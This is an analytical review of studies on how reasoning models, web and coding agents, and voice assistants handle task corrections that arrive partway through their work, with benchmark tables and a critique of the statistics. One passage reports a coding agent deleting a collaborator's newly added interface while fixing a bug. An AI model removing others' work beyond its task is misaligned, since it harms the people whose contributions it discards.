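How a study combines repeated runs also affects its scores. If an agent succeeds on 40% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in three is $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%. Success rates computed this way, like those of Gulati and colleagues, are therefore not comparable with average accuracy, and they overstate how often a user will get the right result from a single run.

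### Closed models

To use the replay procedure, a tester must be able to read the model's reasoning, cut it at a chosen point, and have the model continue from the edited text as if it had written that text itself. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can do this, but the APIs of many closed models don't allow it.

For their substitute test, Wu and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4-Mini's internal reasoning and instructed the model to write its thinking in one marked field of its ordinary response and its answer in another. This made the thinking visible, so they could interrupt it. Self-doubt appeared after updates, as it had in the open-weight models.

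But the model performed far below its normal level in this setup, and the researchers say the results shouldn't count as an evaluation of its native reasoning. Writing out steps on request may also differ from the reasoning the company trained the model to do. The test shows that the failure can occur in a closed model's visible text, but not how often it occurs when the model reasons normally.

Closed models are much easier to test as agents, because the tester can add an ordinary user message between two actions. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-6.1-Sol, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 this way. This setup resembles products that deliver messages between model calls, but it can't replace a test that interrupts the reasoning trace.

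## Results in mathematics and programming, by when the update arrives

Wu and colleagues applied the replay procedure to three open-weight reasoning models. Accuracy fell when the task changed during reasoning, and generally fell further the later the update arrived.

### The main experiment

The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, and Mistral's Magistral-Small-1.2. They have about 8, 20 and 24 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. All three worked on the same problems:

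| Benchmark | Problems | Runs per problem |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 500 | 1 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 60 | 16 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Those released after October 1, 2024 | 1 |

The date limits how many of the programming problems the models could have seen in training, but they may still have seen some because all three came out in 2025.

Before the problem, the model read a system prompt with a notice that the user might send updates during the reasoning, the tags that would mark an update, and an instruction to incorporate whatever they contained. In the runs without prompt guidance, the update appeared between these tags at the cut, with nothing else around it. A model in an ordinary product may not get such a warning, so these conditions were fairly favorable.

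The paper plots accuracy at each position but has no table of the values, and the text describes most of the curves only in words. Anyone who needs exact figures for comparison can rerun the tests with the published code and data. The descriptions support these conclusions:

- Without prompt guidance, updates lowered accuracy, and late updates lowered it most.
- GPT-OSS rarely questioned an update. Qwen3 and Magistral did so more often, especially in mathematics.
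- With prompt guidance, accuracy was higher but still generally fell as updates came later. AIME remained difficult, and Qwen3 still handled updates to programming problems badly.
- GPT-OSS on LiveCodeBench was an exception. With guidance, its accuracy was about the same at every position, at around 95% of the full-information level.

### The "up to 60%" figure

In their abstract, Wu and colleagues report that performance dropped by "up to 60%" when updates came late. They don't say whether this is a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. The difference is small for a model that normally solves 90% of the problems, which would fall to 36% with a relative drop and 30% with a drop of 60 points. A model that normally solves 65% would fall to 26% with a relative drop and 5% with a drop of 60 points.

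The relative reading seems somewhat more likely. On their project page, Wu and colleagues express other results as a share of the full-information accuracy, and in a test of model size they describe a 75% drop in a model's "original accuracy", but neither passage is conclusive. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by publishing the accuracy with and without the interruption instead of only the drop.

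On either reading, 60% is the worst case among many combinations of model, benchmark and position, so it is a poor guide to the effect of a typical update. It also depends on which baseline the researchers subtract from, whereas the comparison between positions does not, because all five cuts come from the same run. The finding that late updates do more harm is therefore more reliable than any one figure for how much harm they do.

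### Forced stops and updates have opposite trends

In tests where the task stayed the same, Wu and colleagues forced models to stop reasoning and answer at the same five positions. Accuracy generally rose with the share of the reasoning trace the model had completed, with a few exceptions such as Magistral on AIME.

The triangle problem shows why the two trends differ. Suppose a model is 90% of the way through the altered version and has found and checked its answer, 22. If the experimenter forces a stop, the model only has to write down 22. If the update arrives instead, the correct answer becomes 31, but the calculation and checks already in the trace support 22.

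If the update arrives at 10%, the model may have written little more than the rule that a triangle's third side must be shorter than the other two combined, which still holds after the update. A longer trace helps after a forced stop because it contains more finished work, but after a necessary update, more of that work belongs to the old task.

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from longer traces when the task is fixed. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, models trained to reason became steadily more accurate as the researchers kept more of the trace. On ScienceQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was high after a small part of the trace and barely changed after that.

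Wu and colleagues also sorted their AIME runs by the length of the full trace and found that problem difficulty mattered. For the three main models, forced stops had almost no effect on the problems with the shortest traces, which were probably the easiest, but clearly lowered accuracy in the middle groups. In the group with the longest traces, the models solved few problems even without an interruption, so a forced stop could lower accuracy only slightly. Late updates lowered accuracy more than early ones in every group, even where forced stops had almost no effect.

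The forced stops used the published problems and the updates used the altered ones, so only the directions of the two trends can be compared, not the accuracy levels. Reasoning leakage also makes early forced stops look less harmful than they are. In one example, Qwen3-1.7B has to stop early on a GSM8K problem about three people's ages. It answers 12, then works through the problem step by step and gives the correct answer, 24. When the researchers wrote the opening of the answer format for the model, which makes leakage harder, accuracy on mathematics dropped. Without leakage, reasoning for longer before a forced stop would probably improve accuracy more.

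### Evidence that the old reasoning causes the drop

Late updates might do more harm for reasons other than outdated work, but running out of room to reason doesn't explain the failures well. Wu and colleagues also saw models give wrong answers after an update when there was no length limit.

Another possibility is that any foreign text in the middle of a trace disrupts the model. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tests this by disturbing traces at points from 0.1 to 0.9 of the way through, while leaving the task unchanged. After an interruption with unrelated text, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus averaged 0.954 out of 1 when the text came at 0.1 and 0.945 when it came at 0.9. LG's EXAONE-Deep-32B scored 0.997 after wrong reasoning was inserted at 0.3. A much smaller model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, was more fragile. Even after a harmless intervention,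 it scored only 0.740 when the intervention came at the midpoint and 0.852 when it came at 0.9.

The disturbance alone probably doesn't explain why late updates are worse. These models may recover from an inserted error because they can reread the problem and see that the error contradicts it. After an update, rereading the problem can instead keep them on the old reasoning, because the original prompt still supports it.

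*The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) examines the role of old reasoning more directly, in diffusion language models. These models draft a whole passage and refine it over many steps, so experimenters can reopen parts that an ordinary language model would have to keep. In an arithmetic task, the experimenters gave a diffusion model called Dream correct evidence either early or late. When they left its reasoning in place, Dream was right 64% of the time after early evidence and 26% of the time after late evidence. When they cleared both the reasoning and the answer and had Dream rebuild them, it was right 38% of the time whether the evidence came early or late.

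The results for late evidence alone are even clearer. They combine Dream with a second diffusion model, LLaDA:

| What the experimenters cleared | Accuracy with correct evidence | Accuracy with corrupted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 21% | 22% |
| The answer and the reasoning | 47% | 17% |

With the old reasoning in place, the models did almost equally well with correct and corrupted late evidence. After the experimenters cleared the reasoning, the models did much better with correct evidence than with corrupted evidence. This suggests that the old reasoning had kept them from using the new information.

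But clearing it lowered Dream's accuracy from 64% to 38% when the evidence had come early, presumably because this also removed reasoning that had already used the evidence. The exact numbers may not apply to models such as Qwen3, which write one token at a time, and new evidence about a question isn't the same as a change to the question.

### Model size

Wu and colleagues also compared three sizes of Qwen3 on the mathematics problems. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the 8B and 32B versions kept their original accuracy after updates, while the 1.7B version lost up to 75%. On AIME, the larger models lost accuracy too.

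The small model, Qwen3-1.7B, seems to have difficulty with updates specifically rather than with interruptions in general. After forced stops, the three sizes performed about equally well, except on AIME, where the larger models had a clear advantage.

It's harder to tell how well the larger models handle updates without guidance, because the description of this test doesn't specify whether the prompts included it. They probably did, since Qwen3-8B needed guidance to do well on the easier problems in the main experiment. If so, the small model's 75% loss occurred even with the same guidance.

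Tests of two other model families also suggest that size helps only up to a point:

- **GPT-OSS:** The 120B version still showed self-doubt after updates, although the guidance text made less difference to it than to the 20B version. When the researchers asked the models to hurry, the larger one did worse, with a panic rate of 52.8% compared with 30.7%.
- **DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama:** DeepSeek made these models by training Meta's Llama models on reasoning traces from its own R1. Even with guidance, the 8B version stayed below its uninterrupted accuracy. It is a weak model to begin with and solves only about 25% of AIME problems without an interruption, so a low score after an update may mostly reflect the difficulty of the problems.

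Developers who want to use a small model in a system that accepts updates should therefore test it on updates directly. The model could score well on ordinary benchmarks, or after forced stops, and still fail to switch to the corrected task. Results from mathematics may not predict how agents handle updates either, since in the web tasks of *When Users Change Their Mind* the large models did best with later updates and the smaller ones did worse.

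### Which findings hold up in other tests

The remaining tests in Wu and colleagues change one part of the main experiment at a time.

| Change | Models and problems | Result after updates |
|---|---|---|
| Other model families | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B and 70B, Nemotron-3-Nano | Same trends as the main models, including higher accuracy with guidance |
| Cuts at paragraph boundaries | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Accuracy still fell with later updates |
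| Positions measured by absolute length | Five models, AIME | Later updates were harder to recover from in every length group |
| Request for speed added to the update | The three main models | No significant change in accuracy |
| Shorter reasoning | Qwen3-8B with Chain of Draft | Self-doubt persisted on AIME and LiveCodeBench |

Late updates lower accuracy in more than one model family, even when they don't cut a sentence in half, and whether their position is measured as a percentage or by absolute length. In the test by absolute length, accuracy fell faster over some stretches of the trace than others, so testing only an early and a late position could miss where it falls fastest.

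NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano showed the same trends as the other models, even though it handles earlier text differently. Ordinary language models can access every earlier token. Nemotron replaces part of that mechanism with layers that compress the earlier text into a fixed-size memory, from which old conclusions could in principle fade. It also keeps some ordinary layers, so the test can't show how a model without them would behave.

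Chain of Draft, a prompting method that asks a model to keep each reasoning step very short, gave slightly lower accuracy across the update positions than ordinary reasoning did. Shorter traces didn't make updates easier to absorb, which suggests that the amount of outdated text isn't the main problem. A brief trace can still contain the wrong count or formula, and the model can still build on it. The lower accuracy isn't evidence that short traces make updates harder to absorb, because Chain of Draft may also reduce accuracy on problems that never change.

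Chain of Draft did not prevent the other failures either. When the researchers forced a stop at 30% of the trace, answers were still 1.38 times their normal length on AIME and 6.27 times on LiveCodeBench. When asked to hurry at the same point on AIME, Qwen3-8B panicked in 13.1% of cases with Chain of Draft and 3.8% without it.

### Later tests and newer models

All of these open-weight models date from 2025, and each run contained one clearly marked update. Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers, most of them at the Russian technology company Yandex, test something similar with a different method.

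In *Asynchronous Reasoning*, Yakushev, Babina and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 split each MATH-500 problem into two parts. The first part wasn't enough to solve the problem, and the second supplied a missing detail or corrected an error. The model being tested started with the first part and received the second after a set number of steps. When the second part came early, accuracy was close to what it was when the model had the full problem from the start. Accuracy fell as the second part came later.

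Their software adds the new text to the original prompt as well as to the reasoning and the partly written answer, so the model doesn't have to rely on a message in the middle of its own reasoning. Accuracy was still lower when the information arrived late. However, the test measures time in absolute steps, and the software does nothing with a message that arrives after the model has finished. In some of the late failures on short problems, the model may never have received the second part.

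The researchers also used 103 mathematics problems from an existing test of long conversations, each split into 5.5 parts on average. Accuracy fell more on these than on the two-part problems. This is consistent with several late messages doing more harm than one, but the last message also arrives later when a problem has more parts.

Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test on newer models in *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*. They gave the two-part problems to Qwen models from version 3.5 onwards. Like Nemotron, these models combine ordinary layers with layers that compress earlier text. They could use a clarification or correction that arrived during their reasoning, but their accuracy still depended on when it arrived.

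The researchers repeated the test with images. They edited 513 images so that the accompanying question could no longer be answered correctly, started the model on the edited version, and later replaced it with the original and a notice that the input had changed. Accuracy fell somewhat faster than with text. They found that the image problems needed less reasoning, so a late correction sometimes reached the model after it had answered. A test that uses absolute steps should count such runs separately, because they don't show whether the model could have revised its work.

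These experiments support the general trend in newer models, but they can't show whether the drop has shrunk since 2025. They use different problems and a different way of inserting the update, and they don't measure position as a share of the trace. The Qwen models are also weaker than the leading closed models of 2026.

*When Context Changes* (2026) offers indirect evidence about stronger models. It tests whether a model can report the current value of a record after the prompt has changed that value many times. Under the heaviest load, GPT-4o, an older model, gave an outdated value in 32 of 36 cases when it reasoned briefly before answering. It made no mistakes on matching prompts without the repeated changes, so the old values caused the errors. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave two outdated values under the same load, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave none.

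Newer reasoning models therefore seem much better at telling which of several stated values is current. But the prompt already contained all the changes when the models began to reason, so the models had no conclusions of their own to revise.

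## Results for agents and voice assistants, by when the update arrives

An agent acts through tools, so its work on an old task can have effects outside the text as well as in it. In a map task from *When Users Change Their Mind*, a user wants to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. The agent opens the directions page, enters downtown Pittsburgh as the start and clicks "Go". The user then writes that the trip starts at Randyland, elsewhere in the city.

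In the failed run, the agent acknowledges the message but leaves downtown in the "From" field, so it reports times for the wrong route. In the successful run, it changes the field and has the site recompute the routes before reporting the difference.

The old entry in the "From" field is stale state, meaning a result, form entry or file that the agent produced under the old task specification and still uses after the update. Unlike a reasoning model, which can't delete outdated lines from its trace, an agent can often overwrite an outdated entry, but it has to notice the entry first. Until then, the site keeps using it in its calculations, so an agent can understand the update and still give the wrong answer.

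Agents can't undo every action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) simulates a change that arrives at four moments. Before the first irreversible action, the agent can go back without penalty, but after the last one, even starting over can't fully restore the quality of the result. The simulation used a stand-in for the language model, so it shows how the penalty grows when a change arrives later, but not how well real agents handle late changes.

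### Web tasks with an update at 60%

*When Users Change Their Mind* tests six models on a benchmark of 165 tasks, set on copies of a forum, a code-hosting service, an online shop, a shop's management system and a map. The table gives the share of tasks in which models met the final goal, first without the update and then with it at the default position.

| Model | Additions | Revisions | Retractions |
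|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Revisions give the clearest evidence that agents used the update, because almost no run succeeded without it. The best model still failed nearly half of these tasks. Without a baseline where agents have the full information from the start, we can't tell how many of those failures came from the late correction.

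Agents that recovered usually did so quickly. For additions, Opus had completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 actions of the update and 55% within 30. Between the same two points, Sonnet went from roughly 40% to 44% and Haiku from 33% to 38%. A developer could use these figures as a rough guide to when an agent should stop and ask for help.

The update lengthened the models' output more when they still failed than when it helped them succeed. On addition tasks that Haiku failed both with and without the update, it wrote an average of 2,624 more tokens when it received the update. On tasks where the update turned failure into success, it wrote only 331 more and took 2.3 fewer actions. Opus wrote 351 more tokens on the tasks it failed either way, and slightly fewer on those where the update turned failure into success.

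### Early and late updates on the web

The researchers also moved the update to other positions. These are the overall success rates, in percent:

| Model | No update | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.9 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 54.5 | 57.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.3 | 47.3 | 44.2 | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.1 | 43.6 | 29.7* | 27.9* | 24.2* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 9.1 | 30.3 | 29.7 | 27.9 | 24.2 |
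| Qwen3-235B | 7.3 | 31.5 | 32.7 | 27.3 | 27.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.3 | 22.4 | 19.4 | 21.2 | 27.9* |

*Probably another model's figure, entered by mistake.

Opus did best with late updates, while most other models did best with early ones. The paper's explanation is that large models reuse their earlier work and fix the parts that are wrong, whereas smaller and open-weight models keep using outdated assumptions and fail to correct the state of the site.

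The data are too weak to establish this. Haiku's figures at the last three positions match DeepSeek's exactly on all five sites. These figures are probably DeepSeek's, because elsewhere in the paper Haiku completes 37% to 38% of tasks after an update at 0.6, whatever the type of update. Mistral's figures at 0.8 also match Qwen's on every site. If they were correct, Mistral's success rate on the shop management system would have to jump from 20.0% at 0.6 to 48.6% at 0.8.

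Without the doubtful figures, the evidence for harm to weaker models is that DeepSeek succeeded on 10 fewer of the 165 tasks and Qwen on 6 fewer, though Qwen did best at 0.4. The 95% confidence interval for a success rate near 30% on 165 tasks is about seven percentage points either way, so both falls could be due to chance. Sonnet doesn't fit the explanation well either, because it is stronger than any of the open-weight models here but did best with the earliest update.

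The result for Opus is firmer. Opus completed 78 tasks with the update at 0.2, then 92, 90 and 94 at the later positions, so timing made almost no difference from 0.4 onwards. The safest conclusion is that late updates didn't hurt Opus's performance on these tasks.

### Coding agents and late changes

A newer study, *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. It tested 17 coding agents on 120 scenarios based on real software repositories. The researchers stopped each agent at nine points, saved its conversation and files, and resumed it twice from each saved state, once with a change to the task or its surroundings and once without. The changes included revised goals, newly disclosed requirements, edits by a colleague and tools that began to work differently.

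Every agent did worse after the change. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, succeeded in 67.35% of the unchanged continuations and 24.79% of the changed ones. Part of this gap is due to a stricter standard, since after a change the agent may also have to preserve someone else's work or collect new evidence. In one run, a collaborator added an interface to the web framework Django while GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug. The agent used the interface at first, then deleted it. All 39 original tests still passed, but Huang and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the agent had removed the collaborator's work.

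The timing analysis measured how often an agent succeeded both with and without the change, comparing the last three update times with the first three. This rate was lower at the later times by 20.05 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra, 15.43 for Claude Fable 5.1, 12.53 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.93 for Claude Opus 5. It was slightly higher at the later times for several open-weight models, including GLM-5.3-Flash (2.97 percentage points) and Kimi-K2.6 (2.20).

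The results show that a late change can greatly lower a strong model's score, so model strength alone can't explain why Opus 4.5 did well with late updates on the web. If strong models were better at repairing work after a late change, they should have lost the least, but they didn't. This doesn't show that weak models handle late changes better, because GLM-5.3-Flash averaged only 5.30% across all nine points and its score had little room to fall. An agent also received credit if it finished the task before the change arrived, which tends to raise the scores at late points.

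Every agent failed on two kinds of change, no matter when they arrived: a change in how a tool or session worked, and evidence that described an earlier state of the code, which is a form of stale state. For example, an agent needs to rerun the tests if a colleague has edited the code since the last test report, even though that report may seem to prove that the program works.

### The same tasks with and without a correction

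Zhu and colleagues make the full-information comparison that the web benchmark lacks. Across 360 pairs of runs by 15 open-weight models, 52 went from success to failure under a correction and 20 went the other way, so the number of successes changed as follows:

$$129 - 52 + 20 = 97.$$

The success rate fell from 35.8% to 26.9%, a loss of 8.9 percentage points, or a quarter of the original successes.

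That is a large loss, given that most of the corrections came before the agent had committed to anything. But in most tasks the tool still returned the old contents along with the notice, so an agent would fail if it noted the correction but didn't read the source again to get the current version.

The losses were concentrated in a few tasks. Two finance tasks and one document question-answering task accounted for 19 of the 52 losses and had no gains. The three software tasks had seven gains and one loss, although they were the only tasks in which the agent had already changed a file. The notice may have drawn attention to a rule that agents otherwise overlooked, but eight changed pairs are too few to tell.

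With only one run per condition, it is impossible to tell which of the 52 failures the correction caused. The net loss of 32 estimates the average effect across these models and tasks, but it is weak evidence about any one model. Gemma 4 31B went from 22 successes to 20 and Qwen3.6-27B from 22 to 18, and repeating the runs could easily reverse their order. The models were also small enough to run on a workstation or a single graphics card, so the loss may be larger or smaller for the leading models.

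### Requirements that arrive one after another

Zhang and colleagues tested more recent models on 181 web tasks, with updates tied to stages of the task. A run could take up to 100 actions. Tasks averaged about seven requirements, so the researchers reported both the share of requirements an agent satisfied and the share of tasks in which it satisfied all of them.

| Model | Requirements satisfied | Tasks fully completed | Average actions |
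|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 73.5% | 42.5% | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 69.8% | 43.1% | 43.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.1% | 36.5% | 43.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 60.4% | 39.2% | 50.9 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 59.8% | 28.2% | 24.9 |

Even with models from autumn 2026, most runs left at least one requirement unmet. The ranking of the models is less certain, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which narrowly led in completed tasks, also helped build the tasks, determined when agents had reached a milestone and judged the results. Its lead may partly reflect a bias toward its own way of working.

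Agents often did worse on requirements that came later in the conversation. GPT-6.1-Sol satisfied 63.1% of the requirements in the initial request but only 28.5% of those from the fourth update onwards. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 70.8% to 40.2%, and Gemini-3.8-Flash from 74.3% to 68.7%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because only the longer tasks have a fourth update, and a requirement counts as unmet if the agent runs out of actions before receiving it.

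The comparison between early and gradual delivery controls for the task. It covers 30 tasks whose updates only add requirements. Overall, gradual delivery raised the score in 32% of pairs, lowered it in 28% and left it unchanged in 40%, but this near-balance hides differences between models:

| Model | Better | Worse | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 11 | 3 | 16 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 15 | 9 | 6 |
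| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 9 | 7 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 14 | 11 |

Qwen seems to have done better with gradual delivery and Claude worse, but neither result is conclusive. If gradual delivery made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as either of these about 6% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues read through the runs and found that giving an agent its requirements gradually can help or hurt. It can lead the agent through useful intermediate stages, but it can also cause rework, make the agent repeat itself on a page or use up its actions. The tasks came from two sources, and in eight of the ten combinations of model and source, agents took more actions when the requirements came gradually. Claude took 14 more actions per task on one source and 11 more on the other.

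### Reacting to an update and satisfying it

Zhang and colleagues checked whether an agent had taken in each update by having a language model read up to three of the agent's next actions and judge whether they fitted the revised request. The five agents scored almost the same, between 66.8% and 69.4%.

These early reactions only weakly predicted the outcome. Depending on the model, agents satisfied 59% to 72% of the update's requirements after a suitable reaction and 47% to 70% after an unsuitable one. The gap was 12 percentage points for GPT-6.1-Sol and only 2 for Gemini-3.8-Flash. In one failed run, the agent worked out that the update allowed a cheaper option but chose the more expensive one.

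The true link may be somewhat stronger than this. Mistakes by the judging model would make the two groups look more alike, and an agent may have good reason to finish a step before it turns to the new request. Still, a test that stops at the acknowledgement or the first few actions will miss many failures.

Coding agents also do better on the new request than on the whole task. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents implemented newly requested behavior on their first response in 77.3% of cases, but some of these responses left earlier requirements unfinished. When a stage failed its checks and the agent received feedback, the agent made the stage fully correct within two more attempts in only 15.4% of cases. Of the successful repairs to a single requirement, 20.9% left another one unmet.

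*DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use desktop software, found that Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4 did better when the user gave a concrete correction than when an interruption forced them to change their plan. The agent has to make the local edit and also check everything else it has done against the revised request, and the edit seems to be the easier part.

### Spoken interruptions

Voice assistants also have to handle updates, with less time to react. Some can listen while they speak, so a user can correct the request in the middle of the answer. Most tests of such interruptions check whether the assistant stops talking and lets the user speak. According to *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey of these tests, few check the state of the conversation or task afterwards.

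Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *EchoChain*, do check it. Their procedure has five steps:

1. One language model plans a conversation, and another writes the user's lines, including the interruption.
2. A speech system turns the lines into audio before the exchange begins, so every assistant hears the same recording.
3. The first exchange runs without an interruption to establish the context.
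4. In later exchanges, the software plays the interruption at a fixed delay after the assistant starts to speak.
5. People who don't know which assistant they are judging score the continuation against a list of criteria for that conversation. The assistant passes only if it meets all of them.

Most of the failures fall into three types. In contextual inertia, the assistant fails to apply the new information, often after acknowledging it. In interruption amnesia, it loses track of a requirement it had already taken into account. In objective displacement, it answers the interruption and abandons the original request. Each assistant took part in 200 conversations and passed fewer than half.

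| Assistant | Passed | Contextual inertia | Interruption amnesia | Objective displacement | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice Agent | 48.5% | 42 | 39 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT-realtime | 45.0% | 29 | 45 | 35 | 1 |
| Amazon Nova Sonic 2 | 26.5% | 73 | 53 | 16 | 5 |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 16.5% | 38 | 65 | 64 | 0 |

The benchmark includes only conversations in which a classifier flagged a failure by one of the assistants. Its cases are therefore unusually difficult, and these rates don't show how often the assistants fail in ordinary use.

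Modi and colleagues measured the effect of the interruption itself by repeating 48 conversations and delivering the same new information after the assistant had finished speaking. Across the four assistants, failures fell from 92 to 55 out of 192, or by 40.2%. The interruption probably caused many of the extra failures, but the selection of conversations may exaggerate its effect, because some of the flagged failures would have disappeared on a second attempt even with the interruption. Without the interruption, the assistants still failed more than a quarter of the time.

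One conversation shows why the moment of an interruption matters even when the delay is fixed. A user asked the assistant to choose between two snacks, smoky potato chips with ginger beer or beef jerky with iced black tea, then interrupted to rule out caffeine. GPT-realtime had chosen the tea, so it needed to change its answer and did. The other three had already chosen the ginger beer, which has no caffeine, so they didn't need to change theirs. Gemini Live kept its choice, but Nova Sonic switched to the jerky with a different drink, and Grok said that the tea contained caffeine and then switched to it.

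Every interruption came after the same delay, so the benchmark can't compare early interruptions with late ones. Other work suggests that fast assistants fix their interpretation of a request very early. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested six voice models that call tools, using recordings of people who correct themselves mid-sentence. The processing that made the assistants fast often kept what the user had said first instead of the correction, and even the best assistants failed to update their actions.

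An assistant following a fixed procedure also has to find its place again. In an example from *IHBench* (2026), a caller making an insurance claim interrupts to say that an address was for work, not home. The assistant has to correct the record, skip the part of the explanation the caller has already heard, and resume at the right step.

### Why late updates don't always hurt agents

Wu and colleagues found that late updates generally hurt reasoning models the most. Results for agents are mixed. Late updates did not hurt Opus 4.5 on web tasks, but strong coding agents performed much worse after late changes. One likely reason is that the harm depends on how much of the model's work the update makes wrong, and an update's timing only shows how much work the model has done.

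Two tasks from Gulati and colleagues illustrate the difference. In one, the user wants data for a spreadsheet but doesn't name a file format. If the agent learns early that the format should be CSV, it produces the right file from the start. Halfway through the task, two of the three models had already chosen JSON and had to discard three to five actions. By 90% of the way through, all three had finished in the wrong format. In the other task, the user doesn't say which database table holds the customer records. The agent looks through the tables to narrow down the possibilities, and what it finds is still useful when the answer arrives.

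Web tasks probably involve a lot of work of the second kind. An agent that has found the right menu or learned how a site's search works can use that knowledge for the corrected request. *When Users Change Their Mind* also describes its updates as information that doesn't invalidate earlier progress. The map case shows this isn't always true, but the agent there had to replace only one entry. In mathematics, the updates used by Wu and colleagues often changed several conditions at once, so a late update could invalidate most of the trace. Search can resemble mathematics in this respect. Thakur and colleagues found that models trained on fixed questions did worse when the question changed during a search.

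Agents also have the advantage of seeing the current page or file after each action, which gives them repeated chances to notice that something no longer fits. A reasoning model without tools can only reread the prompt and its own text. In most agent tests, the update also arrives as an ordinary user message between actions, a familiar format for chat models, whereas Wu and colleagues inserted theirs in the middle of the reasoning trace.

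Part of the difference may come from the models, since Wu and colleagues mainly tested fairly small ones. But Huang and colleagues found losses even with stronger models.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Voice Agents*, use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes stored state, a plan or a request ready to execute. In the spreadsheet task, an agent crosses this boundary when it starts to build the JSON output. Like the milestones of Zhang and colleagues, the boundary can fall at different percentages for different agents. A tester can separate the effect of position from that of commitment by keeping the position fixed and comparing an update that leaves the earlier actions valid with one that overturns them.

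## How models fail to take in an update

A model that answers wrongly after an update may have overlooked the message, rejected it, used only part of it, or understood the new task and made an ordinary mistake, and the answer alone doesn't show which. The most common failure Wu and colleagues report is self-doubt, in which a model questions whether the update is right and continues its earlier reasoning.

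### The jury example

Their main example is the programming problem in which a jury scores bands from 0 to y and the user corrects the range to 1 to y. If y is 5 and there are two bands, the original range allows six scores per band, or 6 × 6 = 36 combinations, while the corrected range allows five, or 5 × 5 = 25. The error from using the old range grows with the number of bands. For ten bands, the old range gives $6^{10}$, or about 60 million combinations, and the new one gives $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million.

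The system prompt tells the model to expect updates and use them. When the correction arrives, the model reacts as follows:

1. It starts to reread the problem, breaks off and quotes the correction.
2. It objects that the original problem gave the range as 0 to y.
3. It repeats that, according to the user, the correct range is 1 to y.
4. It works out that if the scores run from 1 to y, there are y possible values.

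The correction appears in the model's reasoning by step 1, but in step 2 the model reasons back toward the old task. It treats the conflict with the original prompt as a reason to question the correction, although any correction conflicts with what it corrects. In step 4 it reaches the right count, but only as a hypothesis. The printed trace ends there, before the model settles on the old range. With prompt guidance, a short text in the model's own voice that confirms the update, the model goes straight to y choices per band and notes that this changes its earlier analysis.

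### Measuring self-doubt

Wu and colleagues used GPT-5 to label whether the model had doubted the update in each failed run, based on the update and the reasoning that followed it. They then labelled 50 random samples from runs interrupted at $X = 0.3$ themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 44 of them (88%). With so few samples, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 76% to 94%.

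Agreement can also be high by chance when one label is very common. If 80% of the samples showed self-doubt, a labeller who chose that label every time would be right 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

If GPT-5 and the researchers each applied the label to 80% of the samples, chance agreement would be $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, and kappa would be about 0.63. This level of agreement is high enough to show that self-doubt is common, but not to compare two models whose rates differ by a few points.

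At $X = 0.3$, self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after updates. It was more common in mathematics than in programming, but Wu and colleagues show the rates for each model and benchmark only in a chart without printed values.

The 80% doesn't contradict the finding that GPT-OSS rarely questioned updates, because it is a share of errors. If the researchers pooled the errors, a model that fails rarely contributes few of them. The following numbers are invented:

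| Model | Failed runs | Failures with self-doubt | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 270 | 90% |
| B | 250 | 215 | 86% |
| C | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All three | 600 | 490 | 82% |

The 82% figure is almost useless to someone who uses model C, since nine out of ten of that model's failures have another cause. Wu and colleagues don't explain how they combined the models and benchmarks, so this is only the most likely reading. The figure also applies to updates made 30% of the way through the trace, whereas accuracy falls furthest with later ones. Self-doubt may be just as common with later updates, but a model could also fail because it accepts the correction and then reuses an old result.

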